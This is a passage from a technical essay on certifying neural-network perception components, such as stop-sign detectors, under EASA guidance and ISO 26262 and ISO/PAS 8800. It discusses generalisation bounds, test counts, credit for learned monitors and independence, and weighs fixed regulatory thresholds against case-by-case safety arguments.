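| Safe performance on representative test data | Complete and representative data; requirements with thresholds; a quantified generalisation bound | Coverage of listed conditions; a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 independent encounters | An agreed threshold; proof that the list of conditions is complete; support for much lower failure rates |
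| Robustness | Stable behaviour across the entire ODD | Tests with fog, noise and attacks; proofs for small changes or small networks | An agreed set of changes; evidence between the tested images |
| Sensible internal representation | Explanations suited to engineers, authorities and users | Discovered shortcuts; concept scores; tests that remove a cue | An agreed score, and a rule for what a good score is worth |
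| Detection of remaining failures | Risk mitigation, monitoring in operation, safety requirements on AI used as a safety mechanism | Catch rates and false alarm rates for the failures in the test | An agreed way to credit a learned monitor |

Integrity levels specify how rigorous the development work must be, but not how often a network may be wrong. An assessor who receives a recall of 99.8% for stop signs can check the calculation and the data, but must go back to the hazard analysis to find out whether 99.8% is enough.

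Theory can't yet satisfy the generalisation objective in a useful way. For networks of ordinary size, the simple bounds on the error rate calculated from training data exceed 100%. EASA has recognised this difficulty by making part of its guidance on how to comply depend on the results of its MLEAP research project. The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* says the project's purpose was to investigate "the challenging objectives" of the W-shaped process. Generalisation was one of the project's three subjects, along with data completeness and robustness.

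A developer can instead calculate a much tighter limit from fresh verification data, but should agree on this approach with EASA before collecting the data. Meeting the generalisation objective then depends on meeting the data objective, because data from summer test flights alone can't support a limit for snow-covered ground.

Older aviation standards give little guidance on data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, attributes their shortcomings to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. An engineer may know that the aircraft will fly below 10,000 feet in Europe in daylight. Working out from this how many images of gliders against dark forest are needed takes a series of decisions that a conventional list of requirements does not settle.

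Neither testing nor current proofs can meet the demand for stability across the whole ODD. Christensen and colleagues note that no finite test set can establish that a system behaves correctly over a large input space. They also cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance that found no tool both complete and scalable, and a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Their own Safety Net meets the demand by checking every entry in a table, which a camera system can't do. For images, the best available evidence is tests and local proofs, and someone has to decide that the untested remainder is acceptable.

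Shrinking the ODD reduces that remainder, but the safety argument then relies more on the monitor that checks whether the car is still inside the ODD. That monitor is easier to justify if it measures visibility directly than if it is another neural network.

### What credit could mean

Evidence earns credit in certification when it lets a team do less of some other work or make a stronger claim. Aviation and automotive engineers have clear rules for when evidence earns credit in conventional systems. No such rules exist for internal representation or learned monitors, and this is the main gap for both.

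Evidence about internal concepts might satisfy EASA's explainability objective without counting as evidence about the miss rate. If it could raise an assessor's prior confidence from 10% to 90%, the conservative Bayesian calculation for the stop-sign detector would require almost 49,000 fewer test encounters. But nobody has shown that a network with a set IoU of 0.8 for octagons fails less often on the road than one with 0.5. Until researchers establish such a link across many networks, an assessor has no basis for allowing that reduction in testing.

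A team has to deal with a confirmed shortcut under any standard. A regulator could therefore require teams to search for shortcuts now, and judge them by how thoroughly they searched, without deciding how much a clean result counts as evidence of safety.

ISO 26262's treatment of random hardware faults offers a model for assessing monitors. Engineers rate a safety mechanism's diagnostic coverage, the share of faults it detects, as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%). The standard lists typical ratings for common mechanisms, such as low for a parity bit, which detects some errors in a computer's memory. These ratings are based on long experience with faults that behave much the same in every product. A learned monitor has no such rating, because the share of failures it catches depends on the detector it monitors, the data used to train both, and road conditions.

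A team can measure the catch rate itself, but this saves little testing. Suppose it wants to show that undetected misses occur at most once in 10,000 encounters. Testing the detector and monitor together takes 29,956 encounters without an undetected miss. Alternatively, the team can show that the detector misses 1 sign in 1,000 and that the monitor catches 90% of those misses. Showing the 90% catch rate requires 29 real misses, all caught, and because misses are so rare, collecting them takes about 29,000 encounters.

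The two-step argument takes much less work only if the assessor accepts artificial misses, which a team could produce in an afternoon. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor EASA's objectives specify how closely artificial misses must match real ones.

Independence is the other condition for credit. ISO 26262 lets a team split an ASIL D requirement between two elements that each meet ASIL B, if the elements are sufficiently independent. A radar check and a camera network might qualify. Two networks trained on the same images would have trouble qualifying, even on separate computers, because both could fail in conditions missing from those images, such as snow. The standard's traditional concerns are other shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, and do not include gaps in training data.

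### Fixed numbers or case-by-case argument

Some people want standards or regulators to settle more of this in advance, as in Levy and Perl's certification scheme, where the regulator sets the permitted failure probability. This would stop the company that wants to sell the product from choosing its own pass mark, make rival products comparable, and let an assessor with little knowledge of neural networks check the result. A developer would also know when to stop testing, which matters to a small company that has spent five years on an application.

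ISO took the other side when it declined to set detailed requirements. Joyce and colleagues, from the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs, support that choice. They recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim measure for aerospace, rail and nuclear engineering too, since little of its content is specific to cars. They say it addresses the particular risks of AI directly, while other efforts add AI to a conventional approach. The consultancy works on safety arguments, so it has some interest in a system that requires more of them. But the engineering case for ISO's choice is sound, because a miss rate of 1 in 500 could be tolerable for a detector backed by a reliable map and reckless for one that works alone.

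Fixed numbers also give developers an incentive to optimise the number. If a standard required a mean average precision of 0.90, a detector could pass and still miss every half-hidden sign. A figure that is demanding today may also be lax in three years. Case-by-case argument, by contrast, relies on assessors who can recognise a bad argument, and few people have experience of both safety engineering and machine learning. Weak or hurried assessors may accept a persuasive document that lacks sufficient evidence.

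EASA's approach falls between these positions. It sets common objectives, adjusts them to the risk and negotiates the means of compliance within each project. This suits a period when nobody has finished a certification, but it slows the first applicants. Later applicants have little to copy, because the details of a project's evidence usually stay confidential.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all numbers alike. The permitted miss rate for one component depends on the rest of the vehicle, so a general standard can hardly set it. The rules for measuring a miss rate depend much less on the vehicle, so a standard could already require teams to count encounters instead of frames, report a limit at 95% confidence, hold out whole cities from training, show results separately for each safety-critical condition, and test a monitor on kinds of failure its developers never saw. A regulator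 could separately set the tolerable rate of harm for the whole vehicle, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures.

Manufacturers would then have to argue only the step from vehicle to component case by case. Two manufacturers could still arrive at 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, but an assessor could be sure that both figures meant the same thing and could concentrate on whether the map, the second sensor or the lower speed accounts for the difference.
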